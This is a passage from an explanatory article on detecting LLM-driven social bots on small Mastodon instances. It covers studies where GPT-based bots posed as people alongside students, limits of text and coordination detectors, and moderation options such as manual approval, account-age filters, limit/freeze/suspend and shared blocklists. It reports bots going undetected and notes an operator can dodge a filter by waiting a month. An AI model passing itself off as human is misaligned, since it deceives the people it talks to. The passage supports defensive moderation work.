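Coordination detection that grouped accounts by opinion could also have grouped students with bots. The three bots that shared each persona might have expressed similar opinions, but so might the students who played the same persona.

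A machine-text detector would have had a reasonable amount of text to analyze. At 280 characters each, 29 replies come to almost 1,900 tokens. Even at two-thirds of that length, they would exceed the 1,100 tokens that Janga and Zhan estimated for one of their detectors. But that estimate is for continuous text from other sources, and the humans' shorter histories would have produced less stable scores.

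The data would be valuable for testing text detectors because humans and bots wrote about the same news on the same days, under the same instructions. A detector therefore couldn't separate them by date or subject, as it might in fox8-23. People also replied to bots, which avoids the main shortcut in BotSim-24. However, the data covers only 26 different people, so wrongly flagging one of them would change the false-positive rate by almost four percentage points.

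The researchers planned to release the discussions with labels showing whether each account was a human or a bot. In the follow-up, Radivojevic and colleagues used the discussions to test human readers. Neither paper reports running a detector on the discussions.

*Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes another private Mastodon server, at the University of Southern California, where students also failed to identify the bots. These bots ran on GPT-4 Turbo and could refer back to earlier conversations. Before acting, each bot fetched about 30 recent posts and any notifications, and it dealt with the notifications first. This routine might leave a pattern, because people don't answer every mention before doing anything else. But participants typically spent only 20 minutes with five bots and five members of the research team, which is too little activity to show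 what is normal for either group.

### What a small instance can do

Most small instances can't train a detector, but they can make it harder to create accounts in bulk. With manual approval, a moderator reviews each application and can judge the applicant's answer to a question about the community's particular interest. The answer no longer proves much by itself, because a language model can write it. Moderators can combine it with evidence that a model doesn't write, such as a disposable e-mail address or several applications from the same network. None of this is conclusive. Mastodon's documentation warns that different people sometimes share an IP address, and that blocking a large range can shut out legitimate users.

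Software can help moderators decide which accounts to look at. At a 2026 meeting for people who run and build decentralised networks, administrators discussed a tool that the Welsh instance toot.wales was testing. According to the session notes, FediForum's *Stefan's Awesome Admin Tool for automated spam account management and other stuff* (2026), the tool flags accounts with odd characteristics, and moderators can turn off each characteristic or change its sensitivity. A dry run shows which recent accounts the current settings would flag. Being able to adjust and test the settings matters on a Welsh instance because many Welsh names contain long runs of letters that look like consonants to an English speaker, and a filter designed for English might treat them as random. The notes give no error rates.

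Instances can also limit what unfamiliar accounts can do. Users can filter notifications from accounts less than 30 days old, according to Mastodon's changelog, which protects them from unwanted replies without accusing anyone. An operator can avoid the filter by waiting a month. Moderators can set posting limits for declared bots, as Hachyderm does. Under Hachyderm's *Moderation Actions and Appeals Process*, an account that breaks such rules may be frozen or suspended, though not necessarily permanently.

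When moderators suspect an account but can't be sure, the choice of penalty matters:

| Action | Effect | If the moderators were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Hides the account from local users who don't follow it | They can reverse it |
| Freeze | Stops a local member from using the account | They can reverse it, and the posts remain |
| Suspend | Removes the account and its posts from public view | They can restore the data for 30 days, but some follows from other servers may be lost |

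All three actions apply only on the moderators' own instance. If they limit one of their own members, the account remains fully visible on other instances. If they suspend a remote account, it disappears only from their instance. A member or a bot operator who loses an account can start again on another instance.

Shared blocklists spread warnings between servers, but they generally name whole servers. They work well against a server that exists to send spam, but poorly against one persona on a large, respectable server, because blocking that server would cut off thousands of ordinary people. *Fediverse Blocklists*, a study based on interviews and observation, points out that lists tend to grow, allow only a yes or no, and don't include the criteria behind them. An administrator who imports a list may therefore block a server without knowing why.

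The version 5.0 beta includes an experimental feature that keeps blocklists synchronised. Mastodon's funded plan lets administrators choose between applying other people's lists automatically and reviewing each entry first. Review takes longer, but administrators can notice a mistake before their members lose contacts on another server.

False accusations are especially harmful in small communities. On an instance with 77 active accounts, a detector with the 1.7 percent false-positive rate from the earlier example would wrongly flag about one member each time it screened everyone, even if the instance had no bots. That is manageable if a moderator talks to the member, but not if the software suspends accounts automatically. Kingsbury, quoted in Willison (2025), writes that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".
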